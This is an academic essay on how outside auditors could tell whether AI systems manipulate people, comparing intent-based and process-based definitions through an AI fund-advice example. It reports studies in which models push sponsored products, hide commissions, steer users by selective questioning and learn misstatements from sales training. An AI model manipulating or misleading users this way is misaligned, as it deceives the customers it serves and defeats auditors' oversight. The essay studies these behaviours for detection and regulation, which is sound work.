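# Intent-based and effect-based criteria for detecting manipulation by AI systems

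## Manipulation and the position of an outside auditor

Manipulation is a kind of influence that most people distinguish from both honest argument and force. Advertisers, politicians, parents and friends all use it at times. AI systems now advise people on what to buy and where to work, so researchers also have to ask whether software can manipulate people and how anyone could tell.

The wording of a message is rarely enough to show whether it is manipulative. Suppose an AI investment assistant writes to a customer: "Fund B beat Fund A last year. People who waited last spring regret it. The offer closes on Friday." Every sentence is true. If the firm that runs the assistant earns a commission on Fund B and has told the assistant not to disclose this, many people will call the message manipulative. But if the assistant has worked out that Fund B suits this customer and that missing the deadline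 would cost her money, the same message looks like useful advice.

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to build parts of online shops, such as deal banners and membership forms, and then labelled the deceptive ones by hand. After thirty components, they began asking each model to explain its design as well, because "visual output alone often underspecifies intent". A red button, for example, may be decorative or may be meant to pressure the shopper. The explanations made the labelling more reliable, but they are also model outputs and may not describe what actually produced the design.

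The problem is hardest for an outside auditor. This is a person or organization that judges whether an AI system manipulates, and that is independent of both the company that built the system (the developer) and the company that offers it to customers (the deployer).

### Between persuasion and coercion

Rational persuasion is influence by offering evidence and reasons that the target can assess. Coercion is influence by threat or force that leaves the target no acceptable alternative. Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. His reasons have not persuaded her, and he is unwilling to use force. He might instead make her feel guilty about her preference, heighten her fear of some part of her plan until she changes her mind,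 or make it clear that he will sulk or end the friendship if she goes ahead.

Threatening the friendship comes close to coercion because it penalizes refusal, but it is a penalty Tonya could accept. Playing on her fear is closer to persuasion. What she fears may be a real drawback of the plan, in which case Irving is pointing to a reason and exaggerating it. The line about regret in the fund message is an example. Whether making someone feel guilty is manipulative can depend on facts outside the conversation. The Encyclopedia's entry allows that if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, then perhaps Irving does not manipulate her by making her feel guilty about it.

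The middle ground between persuasion and coercion also includes many influences that are not manipulative. A graphic warning about smoking may move people without telling them anything new, and an applicant who dresses up for an interview gives the employer almost no evidence of what he is like on other days. Few people would call either of these manipulative. A definition of manipulation therefore has to do more than place it roughly between persuasion and coercion.

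### What counts as manipulation, and when it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates an identification question (which forms of influence are manipulative?) from an evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). In one of its examples, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is the interrogator who has to find it. If he manipulates her into revealing where it is, he seems justified. On one account, manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed by other considerations, here the lives at stake. On another, there is only a presumption against manipulation, which sometimes lapses altogether, as it plausibly does for trickery in games.

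Some philosophers doubt that the question of whether an influence is manipulative can be separated so cleanly from the question of whether it is wrong. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) discusses whether "manipulation" resembles "kindness", a word that both describes and praises a person. Against this, it cites the philosopher Allen Wood, who imagines a politician being applauded for silencing a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of calling security. Wood also argues that when people explain what is wrong with social media by saying that it is manipulative, the explanation would lose much of its force if "manipulative" already meant "influencing people wrongly". The same applies to an auditor's report. A finding of manipulation is most useful to a regulator if it describes something the system did, which the regulator can then weigh against whatever good the system does.

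Most proposed answers to the identification question use one of three kinds of criteria. An intent criterion classifies influence as manipulative only if the influencer has a certain aim, such as leading the target into a mistake. A process criterion classifies influence by how it acts on the target's reasoning, for instance whether it escapes the target's notice. An effect criterion classifies influence by the change or harm it produces in the target.

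Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, list four things that a definition of manipulation by AI might draw on. Intent, covertness and harm correspond roughly to the three criteria. The fourth is incentives, meaning whether a behaviour raises the reward the system receives during training. Irving has no exact counterpart to incentives, and understanding why they matter requires knowing how an AI system comes to write what it writes.

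### How a reply comes about, and whose aim it might serve

The developer first trains a model on a very large body of human writing, from which it learns to continue text as people do. That writing includes plenty of sales talk, and Carroll and colleagues note that models trained on internet text seem to pick up manipulative behaviour. The developer then trains the model on feedback, using scores from people or programs, or customers' clicks and purchases, to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If pressuring customers increases sales, training on sales will favour pressure whether or not anybody wanted it.

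Once the assistant is in service, the deployer adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that customers normally do not see. The user's message comes last, and its wording can greatly change the model's response. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a system prompt with a mild hint in favour of sponsoring airlines. The ten open models recommended a sponsored flight, at about twice the price of the alternative, in 46.9% of trials. This fell to 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table.

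Anyone asking about the aim of a reply has to say whose aim they mean. The developer may have wanted satisfied users, or just a high score. The deployer may want sales. Whether the model can have an aim at all is disputed. Jongepier and Klenk describe a common view that only an agent capable of forming intentions can manipulate; if software is not such an agent, it is at most a human manipulator's tool. But there may be no such human. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) gives the example of an automated A/B test, in which a program shows visitors two versions of a web page, measures which works better and installs it. A designer who only wanted a "good" page can end up with one that exploits its visitors.

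Some recent experiments treat the model as having leanings of its own. In one task from *Value Leakage* (2026), a user with a job offer asks for research papers to help decide between two companies. The setup gives the model a potential conflict of interest involving its own developer. A second model grades whether the reasoning and the final answer admit the conflict, merely mention it or deny it. *Value Leakage* argues that a model's own values silently shape its answers. If so, an auditor who has cleared both the developer and the deployer may still have missed bias that comes from the model itself.

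### Four origins of the fund message

The fund message could have come about in at least four ways:

1. *Commission.* The deployer told the system to push Fund B, on which it earns a commission, and not to mention the commission.
2. *Sales training.* Nobody gave such an instruction, but the system was trained on completed sales, and messages like this one closed sales.
3. *Imitation.* The system reproduces the style of the sales copy in its training data.
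4. *Advice.* The system judged that Fund B suits this user and that the deadline matters to her.

There is direct evidence for the commission case. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 models to recommend flights, using a system prompt that encouraged but did not order them to favour airlines that paid commission. Eighteen recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The models rarely lied about the flights, but they often did not disclose that a recommendation was sponsored; Claude 4.5 Opus left this out 98% of the time.

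Such instructions work on real people too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 readers choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. Of the readers who used a search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. The closest match to the fund assistant is a chatbot that was also instructed to hide what it was doing. Fewer of its readers, 40.7%, chose a sponsored title, but they scored only 9.5% on average at identifying the promoted books.

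The evidence on sales training is thinner. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write pitches for electronic goods, let simulated shoppers choose between pitches, and trained the models on the winners. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% in one model. It rose from 2.28% to 2.60% in the other, which was also trained on the shoppers' comments. These changes are small, and the shoppers were a language model playing different characters. However, real people also preferred the second model's trained pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The result is relevant because nobody told the models to mislead. But the measure counted only misstatements, so a message as accurate as the fund message would presumably have passed.

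Imitation is the hardest of the four to isolate. When Chen and colleagues stated no business aim, 52.5% of the shop components still contained a deceptive design, and including a list of sales targets raised that share by 15.8 percentage points. Their prompt asked for components that closely resembled real shops, which invites copying. But the models did not reproduce the mix of tactics found in real shops. Tactics that play on social pressure or common biases made up 91% of the deceptive designs in an earlier survey of human-made shopping sites, but 14% of those the models produced. All four models had also been trained on feedback, so the experiment cannot show how much of the result is due to imitation.

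A sponsored system can give good advice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulated test of shopping assistants, deliberately includes cases in which the sponsored product is the best one for the user. It also describes how an assistant can steer a user without saying anything false, by asking only about the feature on which the sponsored product excels. The user answers truthfully and the recommendation follows from her answers, but she ends up with a product she likes less than she would have liked the alternative. Real messages may also have mixed origins, since a firm can earn a commission on a fund that suits the customer.

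### What an auditor can see

How well an auditor can tell the four origins apart depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes several types, using terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word. White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values it computes while producing a reply). The paper also uses the term outside-the-box access for documents and data about how the system was built and deployed. When auditing for manipulation, it helps to add two kinds of access that involve the system's users.

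| Access level | What the auditor can use | What it could add in the fund case |
|---|---|---|
| Saved transcripts | Conversations that have already taken place | How often customers with different needs received the same pitch |
| Free querying (black-box) | Replies to inputs of the auditor's choosing | Whether the pitch changes when the customer's circumstances do |
| Experiments with users | Choices of people assigned at random to the assistant or to a baseline, such as a plain list of funds | How many more people buy Fund B because of the assistant |
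| Training and deployment records (outside-the-box) | System prompt, training data, reward, internal test results | The commission instruction, or the use of sales as a reward |
| Model internals (grey- and white-box) | Probabilities, activations, weights | Traces of the computation that produced the message |

Having one kind of access in the table does not imply having the others. An auditor with the model's complete weights may never have seen the commission agreement, and a single page of the deployer's instructions could reveal more about the commission case than months of studying the weights. An auditor who queries the live assistant as a customer cannot change the hidden system prompt, while one who queries the bare model can vary the prompt but is no longer testing the system that customers use.

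In practice, auditors work mostly with black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators often cannot examine a model's internals, receive little verifiable information, and have days for work that might need weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that even this limited access depends on the developer's discretion.

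Outside auditors have begun to gain more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two occasions on which outsiders examined a leading developer's internal systems from inside the company. In March 2026, one member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks testing the monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident, but they could not query the model involved. An Illinois law, SB 315, now requires large developers to arrange an independent audit every year. But these arrangements concern catastrophic risks and the developers' own use of AI. The investment firm that deploys the assistant would hold the commission instruction, and an evaluator at the developer's offices might never see it.

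### Judging one reply and judging a system

A customer who regrets buying Fund B wants to know whether the message she received manipulated her, while a regulator deciding what to do about the assistant wants to know how it treats customers in general. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions can be of little use in answering the other.

In an example of a single reply from *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a model advises a company on whether to cut a research programme. In its reasoning trace, which the recipient does not see, the model notes that the chief executive's bonus depends on an operating income of $9.8 million, that the projection is $30,000 short, and that the cut would save $75,000. The recipient sees a shorter rationale, which may leave out such a point. Short texts leave out many things, and the study concludes that the omission does not establish deliberate concealment.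 For the same reason, the fund message's failure to mention a commission may not be deliberate.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that querying an AI system repeatedly is easy, while doing the same with a human salesperson would be awkward. Partly for this reason, it treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. Repeated queries can reveal behavior that a single reply does not show. Under the sponsorship prompt of Maier and colleagues, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45 of 100 trials. Someone who read only one of the other 55 replies might have had no reason to suspect that the prompt mentioned sponsors.

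Rates have weaknesses too. Casper and colleagues warn that a rate depends on which inputs the auditor thought to try, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. Grading errors can also distort a rate. Maier and colleagues at first found that models concealed a sponsorship in only 3% of cases, whereas the original study had reported about 96%. Their grading model had read the hidden reasoning along with the reply, and it counted the sponsorship as disclosed to the user because the word "sponsor" appeared in that reasoning.

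Even a reliable rate does not settle the customer's complaint, because an assistant may press Fund B on hundreds of people who have no use for it and the fund may still suit her.

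## Definitions by the manipulator's aim

One way to settle the customer's complaint is to ask what the sender of the message was trying to do to her. Jongepier and Klenk observe that philosophers almost always portray manipulation as intentional. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, says the dominant view, if there is one, is that a manipulator intentionally bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities.

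Definitions of manipulation can require different intentions. Suppose a human salesman wrote the fund message. He presumably intended a *result*, that the customer buy Fund B. He may also have intended the *means*, mentioning regret and the Friday deadline in order to hurry her. And he may have intended the *badness of the means*, if he thought she had no good reason to hurry and wanted her to feel that she did. An honest adviser can also intend the result and the means, since some clients do need to be hurried. A definition that required only these two intentions would count good advice as manipulation, so each of the main definitions adds a different requirement.

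### From recklessness to leading astray

The philosopher Marcia Baron gives the least demanding of these definitions. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she describes manipulation as the aim of getting someone to do what one wants, together with recklessness about the means. The manipulator need not think she is manipulating anyone, or even notice that she has this aim.

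Other definitions add concealment. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum write of "imposing a hidden influence", which suggests a deliberate act, although their definition depends mostly on what the target fails to notice. Gregory Whitfield and Radim Belohrad focus on hidden intentions. Whitfield's manipulator tries to get someone to choose differently from how he believes she wants to choose, using methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them. Belohrad's manipulator always pretends to have motives other than his real ones. A salesman who poses as a neutral adviser while earning a commission fits both descriptions, but a teenager who nags for a new phone fits neither, because his parents know exactly what he wants. Whitfield answers that plausible deniability is enough, but it is hard to see why nagging would depend even on that.

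Claudia Mills, Robert Noggle and Massimo Renzo include the badness of the means in their definitions. For Mills, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons as if they were good ones. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) extends the idea to desires and emotions. In Noggle's view, people ideally believe what is true, attend to what is relevant, want most what they think they have most reason to do, and have emotions that fit the situation. Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone further from these ideals. In one example, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be planning lay-offs, because he can bully her more easily when she is anxious. The reminder is true but irrelevant to the decision, and Jack wants it to dominate her attention.

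Renzo (2025) describes manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fall short. One way to fall short is to do the right thing for the wrong reason. A salesman could therefore manipulate a customer into buying a fund that is good for her.

Mills requires only that the manipulator know a reason is bad, whereas Noggle and Renzo require the manipulator to want the target to be moved by a bad reason. Salesmen seldom care whether their customers reason badly, so long as they buy. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, asks whether Noggle's manipulator aims at a faulty state of mind or simply at a particular one. For example, a school cafeteria manager might arrange the food so that pupils choose more of the healthy dishes. He wants them to eat salad, and if they choose it for no good reason, that is a side effect. Noggle could reply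 that the manager is not manipulating anyone, since the 1996 account treats non-rational influence as a kind of counselling when it moves the target towards what the influencer sees as the target's ideal.

That reply does not help with another of Klenk's cases. A politician who does not care about the environment wins over environmentally minded voters with good arguments for protecting it. She is not trying to make their beliefs worse. If she manipulates them at all, it is because of her hidden motives. Whitfield and Belohrad can therefore explain this case and Noggle cannot, though their accounts leave out some open manipulation that Noggle's covers.

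### Bad by whose standard?

Mills and Noggle both judge the influence by the manipulator's own standards. Noggle considers two alternatives. An objective standard would need a test of which facts are relevant to a decision and how much anger or regret it calls for, and nobody has one. The target's own standard avoids this problem, but the influencer may not know what it is.

Noggle gives two reasons for preferring the influencer's standard. First, lying already works this way, since someone who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Second, forbidding manipulation makes little sense if people cannot tell when they are doing it. People can be sure of what they themselves think is relevant or appropriate for the other person.

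The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jason Hanna for the opposing view, that the reason or state of mind must be objectively faulty. Anne Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

The dispute affects which cases count as manipulation. Suppose the salesman wrongly believes that last year's returns are an excellent guide to next year's. On Noggle's account he is mistaken but not manipulative, while on Hanna's the reason he gives is still a bad one, even though he is sincere. Now suppose he steers the customer to Fund B thinking it a poor choice for her, but it happens to be the right one. Noggle's comparison with lying still implies that he is a manipulator, though by an objective standard it is hard to fault the choice he led her to.

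### The case for requiring intent

The best argument for an intent criterion is that the same technique can be manipulative when one person uses it and harmless when another does. In an example of Noggle's, a friend describes starving children in vivid detail to make you give their suffering the weight she thinks it deserves. A crooked fundraiser could use the same words. No list of manipulative techniques will separate the two cases, because the difference lies in whether the speaker is trying to move you toward or away from the response she thinks is warranted.

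Intent also separates manipulation from accidental influence. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jessica Pepp and colleagues describe Daniel, who has left a destructive relationship built on heavy drinking. While shopping, he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, which fills him with longing and makes him want to buy alcohol. The stranger has unintentionally made Daniel's desires worse but has not manipulated him.

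Failed attempts also support defining manipulation by the manipulator's aim. In one of Noggle's cases, Satan tempts the fasting Christ to turn stones into bread. Christ refuses, but Satan has still acted manipulatively. A criterion based only on changes in the target would miss this case.

Intent-based definitions also fit the way people blame each other. Baron imagines someone apologising for manipulating you and saying that she didn't mean to, didn't realise she was doing it, and would have acted differently had she known. Jongepier and Klenk explain that Baron finds this apology strange because it implies that manipulation can be unintentional. The example is not entirely clear, though, because Baron also allows that a manipulator may be unaware of her aim. On that view, "I didn't realise" should sound natural, and only "I didn't mean to" should sound odd.

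Noggle accepts that the criterion is hard to apply. To find out whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, one has to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Friends may know these things about each other, but strangers seldom do. Noggle concludes that society should teach people to examine their own intentions instead of trying to punish manipulation. This does not help regulators, who are strangers to the people they regulate.

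### Joan, children and the sincere adviser

Kate Manne's example of Joan gives a reason to doubt that people know when they are manipulating others. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who, she thinks, pay her too little attention. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, it seems right both that the gifts are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty and that Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne suggests that people can behave manipulatively even when they consciously intend not to.

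A defender of the intent criterion can deny that Joan manipulates anyone or, more plausibly, reply that her intention is unconscious. Manne, at least tentatively, agrees that a manipulator must have some such motive, as Pepp and colleagues note in Jongepier and Klenk's collection. Joan is then a counterexample only to the claim that manipulation requires conscious intent. But the second reply gives up one of Noggle's reasons for judging by the influencer's own standard, since Joan cannot find out by introspection that she is manipulating her relatives. Other people would have to infer it from her conduct, such as whether the gifts stop once the relatives start calling.

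Children raise a different difficulty, because they sulk and nag before they are old enough to form the complicated intentions that some definitions require. Noggle accepts that much of this is not manipulation, though many parents would disagree. He argues that many sulking children sincerely believe their wishes matter more than other people's, so accusing them of manipulation makes no more sense than accusing someone of lying for saying what he believes. Baron's definition fits these cases better, because a four-year-old who nags for an ice cream wants a result and does not worry about how she gets it. But the definition still needs an account of what recklessness means in a person too young to take care.

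An adviser might tell clients in good faith that those who wait always regret it, because his firm has taught him so. The philosopher Gillian Brock put a similar case to Noggle, about a sincere advertiser. Noggle replies that sincerity makes the influence non-manipulative, just as an eccentric who believes the earth is flat is not lying when he preaches it. We can still criticise such people on other grounds. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not manipulating his listeners, on this view, but he may be doing something worse than a cynic who only pretends to share those fears.

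This is consistent, but it would let a firm stop manipulating its customers merely by hiring salesmen who believed the pitch. One way to avoid this is to use Baron's recklessness criterion, which would cover an adviser who wanted the sale and never checked whether the advice was sound. It would not cover one who checked carefully and was still wrong, which seems right.

The other way is to look for a manipulator behind the adviser. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) retells a story by the philosopher Joel Rudinow about Smith, who wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic. The clinic turns him away, so he climbs a water tower. The police talk him down, bring him back and sincerely suggest that the clinic admit him overnight. Smith manipulates the clinic through the police, as a firm that knew its adviser's advice was bad could manipulate its customers through an adviser who didn't know.

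### When the influencer is a machine

A program that finds its designs by trial and error, like the automated A/B test, is a harder case than any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a program may well settle on designs we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. But perhaps no person has ever looked at these designs, and the program has no beliefs about whether they give people good reasons.

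One response is to drop the intent requirement. Sven Nyholm, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, cites Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, who do this for deception. In their view, a machine deceives people if it leaves them with false ideas, whether or not it could intend to. But the stranger in the shop also left Daniel worse off, so a definition of manipulation without intent needs some other way to exclude accidents.

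The opposite response is that only people manipulate, and machines are their tools. Nyholm has some sympathy with this view. A self-driving car has limited agency, since it finds its own way from one place to another, but no current technology can act on moral reasons or be held responsible for what it does, and Nyholm follows Baron in treating manipulativeness as a vice. On this view, if no human is using the machine to manipulate, the customer has no grounds to complain of manipulation, however the message influenced her.

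Nyholm's position is in between. Just as a robot may have the facial expressions of an emotion without the feeling, a machine may treat people in a "manipulation-like" manner. It may also belong to a team of humans and machines that manipulates people, because humans design, monitor and update it and pursue their goals through it. Pepp and colleagues consider treating talk of manipulative machines as a useful pretence, like saying that a thermometer "tells" people the temperature. Calling a video site's algorithm manipulative might help people criticise its developers and decide how to regulate it, even if the word is not strictly true of it.

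This looser usage is sensible, but an auditor cannot use it alone to decide which machines to call manipulative. A machine without intentions can resemble a manipulator only in how it acts on people or in what happens to them, so the auditor needs a process or effect criterion to judge the resemblance.

The remaining response traces the machine's behaviour back to its designer. Where the designer wanted customers to buy for bad reasons and built a system to bring that about, all the definitions above apply as usual. Where the designer wanted only sales, one can fall back on lack of care: the system manipulates because its designer did too little to keep it from doing so. (Klenk goes further and makes a kind of negligence the whole of manipulation.)

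But the designer may have neither intended nor foreseen the behaviour. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, also in Jongepier and Klenk's collection, argue that this is normal for systems that maximise users' engagement, whose manipulation cannot be traced to any individual's explicit or implicit intentions. A criterion based on lack of care covers some of these cases, but not those in which the designer tested the system thoroughly and still missed something, even though visitors to her page are treated exactly as a careless designer's would be.

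This version of the intent criterion is also circular. It requires the designer to take care that the system avoids manipulative ways of treating people. But if only an aim can make influence manipulative, and the system has no aims, there is nothing for her to avoid. She can be careless about manipulation only if some of the system's behaviour is manipulative by another standard, so this version relies on rival criteria.

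The people who run the system might also learn only later, from complaints they read in June, that the page moves visitors by bad reasons. If they then leave the page unchanged, Mills's definition begins to apply to them, although it did not apply in May, when the page was the same. This makes sense as a judgement about the people in charge, but it is an odd way to classify a web page.

### Whose intent decides each origin of the fund message

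For the fund message, then, the verdict depends on which definition one adopts and on whose intentions one examines.

| Origin | Whose intent decides | Aim plus recklessness (Baron) | Hidden intentions (Whitfield, Belohrad) | Known or intended badness (Mills, Noggle, Renzo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | The deployer's | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative, unless the deployer sincerely believes in the pitch |
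| Sales training | That of whoever chose sales as the reward | Manipulative if they were reckless about what the system would learn | Not manipulative, unless they disguised their aim | Not manipulative, unless they knew what it had learned |
| Imitation | The model's, if it has any | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Advice | The model's or, failing that, the deployer's | Not manipulative if the judgement was careful | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |

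In the *commission* case, the deployer wanted the sale and ordered the concealment but left the wording to the system, so it is possible that nobody at the firm thought of playing on regret. The firm has a defence if it honestly considers Fund B the best choice for everyone and hides the commission only because it thinks customers would give it too much weight. By its own standards, it is then not trying to lead them astray. It cannot defend itself by showing that the fund happened to suit this customer, because if it believed the fund was wrong for her, it still tried to mislead her.

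In *sales training*, the people who chose the reward may work for the developer or the deployer. They wanted more sales and may never have thought about regret or Friday deadlines. Recklessness is the most promising charge against them. El and Zou found that training on simulated sales slightly increased misstatements that nobody had asked for. A company that trains on sales after that result will find it harder to call the risk unforeseeable.

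In the *imitation* case, there is almost nobody whose aim we can examine. The copywriters whose work the system learned from may have wanted to rush their own readers, but they weren't thinking of this customer or this fund, and the developer wanted fluent text. Unless the model has an aim of its own, the message is not manipulative under any of these definitions, even though its wording is identical to that of the message in the commission case.

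In the *advice* case, if the model can have aims, it resembles an honest adviser, and any misjudgment of the customer's needs is an honest mistake. But if it favours Fund B because of a leaning of its own, which the *Value Leakage* experiments suggest is possible, its intent could make the message manipulative even though the developer and the deployer are both innocent. Some researchers define intention mathematically, in a way that a program could satisfy. If a model cannot have aims, whether the message is manipulative depends on the deployer's aim, which may not be to help. A firm might install an impartial assistant because it expects impartial-sounding advice to sell Fund B to people who do not need it. The firm would then be like Smith, and the assistant like the police at the clinic.

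## Definitions by what the influence does to reasoning

A process criterion judges the three sentences about Fund B by how they affected the customer's thinking before she made her decision, regardless of what the firm or the model wanted. This is attractive when the influencer is a machine, which may have no aims. It also fits the common idea that manipulation bypasses people's reason, whereas honest argument appeals to it. But that idea is hard to make precise, and most attempts either leave out familiar kinds of manipulation or include influences that nobody minds.

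### From bypassing to hidden influence

An influence literally bypasses reason if the target's thinking plays no part in it. The usual example is subliminal advertising, in which the words "Drink Coke" flash up too briefly for anyone to notice and the audience then buys Coke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that such messages almost certainly work far less well than people imagine, although the EU's AI Act bans some systems that use them. If they did work, they would clearly be manipulative, but hardly anything else would count as manipulation under this literal definition. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty, for example, she still thinks about what to do, and her guilt is part of what she considers.

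Gorin describes a manipulator who depends on his targets' reasoning. Jones, a religious sceptic running for US president, quotes scripture at rallies to attract religious conservatives. They infer that he is like them and vote for him. If Jones thought they couldn't make that inference, he would have no reason to quote scripture.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers framing. In another of Gorin's cases, Dr Rasmussin has a ninety-year-old patient who insists on a treatment he considers futile. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down. She knows that he is informing her, but she doesn't know that his choice of wording changed her mind.

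Nagging and guilt trips are the standard counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden, since they are hard not to notice. Whitfield and Belohrad appeal to hidden motives instead. This replaces a criterion about process with one about intent, and it still excludes a teenager who nags for a phone, because the teenager's motive is obvious.

There is some evidence that influence works better when it is concealed. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. Just under half used an interface that tagged manipulative replies and, on request, explained the tactic and the incentive behind it. Their beliefs moved 78% less in the chatbot's direction than those of the other users. However, the interface exposed tactics and motives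 together, so the experiment cannot show which kind of concealment mattered. A notice also warned these users that the chatbot could be manipulative, and they may simply have stopped trusting it.

### Emotions, and reasons good and bad

Guilt trips and nagging count as manipulation if a non-rational influence on someone's decision is enough. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But this definition also covers putting a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, or asking a child how she would feel if somebody took her toys. One can answer that fear is a reasonable response to lung cancer, and that reason should include emotions that fit the facts. This seems right, but as the Encyclopedia points out, we still need a way to identify which appeals to emotion are manipulative, and the definition was supposed to provide one.

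Jason Hanna adds that the influence must make the target's deliberation worse, which depends on what deliberation is for. Gorin first considers the view that the purpose of reasoning is to help people achieve their own ends. Rasmussin interferes with his patient's reasoning in this sense, because she wants every treatment she can get. But a doctor might use the same framing trick to help a severely depressed patient make a choice that agrees with her own considered judgement. The trick makes up for reasoning that the illness has impaired, and Gorin still calls it manipulation.

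In a grimmer case, Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, presents the best arguments against God's existence, and Jacques thinks them over and kills himself. Nothing stopped Jacques from reasoning well by his own standards. To explain what went wrong, one has to say that reasoning should lead people to what they *really* have reason to do, and that Jacques had no good reason to die.

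Gorin also has two counterexamples to this wider view. In one, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. He gives you sensible advice and sound arguments until then to win your trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. In the other, a candidate called Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gases. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, which happen to be the right ones, argues well for them and wins. In both cases, people do what they have good reason to do, and do it for those reasons, but Gorin thinks they have still been manipulated.

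The election is a less clear example than it seems, because most of Green's voters opposed her environmental policies and did not know how much those policies mattered to her. Their reasoning lacked a fact they would have wanted. The thwarted liar is harder to explain away, though a defender of the process criterion could argue that he was only preparing to manipulate you.

In later work that the Encyclopedia quotes, Gorin calls manipulation a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". A manipulator may offer good reasons, but he offers them only because they work. Jones fits this definition well, since he would presumably quote a different book to a different electorate. A teacher also picks arguments her pupils will find convincing, but she would drop an argument if she discovered it was wrong. It remains unclear which reasons an honest influence has to track. For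 example, a fund may be good for the customer's retirement and bad for the climate, and she may care about only one of these.

### Tricks, pressure and things left unsaid

Another family of accounts starts from deception. A liar tricks people into a false belief, and a manipulator may also trick them into an unsuitable emotion or into attending to the wrong thing. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello into groundless jealousy. Anne Barnhill's version describes manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions such that she falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically not in her self-interest. Unlike Noggle's 1996 account, this definition does not mention the influencer's aims, so it can apply to a machine without modification.

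Nagging is again a problem, because parents who buy the phone to get some peace need not have any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Noggle's "Mistake Account" of 2025 tries to cover such cases. It treats all manipulation as influence that works by getting the target to make a mistake, and it counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake. Parents who give in while still believing that the phone is a bad idea make this mistake. But they might instead sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. Noggle would then have to say that the teenager made refusing unpleasant but did not manipulate them.

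Someone can also mislead by selecting true evidence. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna argues for a position she believes is true and well supported. She withholds some facts about fetal development because she thinks Bob would wrongly count them against it. All her arguments may be sound, but Bob would reasonably object if he found out.

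On Breakey's definition, Anna manipulates Bob only if she deliberately leaves the facts out because she worries they would mislead him, and only if Bob has no compelling reason to expect this. If she ran out of time, she has a good defence. But Bob hears the same arguments in both cases, and they affect his reasoning in the same way, so the cases differ only in Anna's intent.

Other process definitions reintroduce intent less openly. Hanna requires the *intentional* use of non-rational means, Renzo writes of *intentionally* interfering, and Gorin's influencer *deliberately* fails to track reasons. Without these words, it is hard to explain why the stranger who reminded Daniel of his former partner did not manipulate him. Barnhill's definition contains no such word, and it is not obvious how the definition would exclude the stranger.

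Bob's expectations matter as well. People know that salesmen leave out the drawbacks, so Breakey would not object to a one-sided pitch from someone who is plainly selling. The fund assistant is a harder case because the customer may take it for an adviser, and then she has no reason to suspect that it is leaving out the fees.

### Turning process into a checklist

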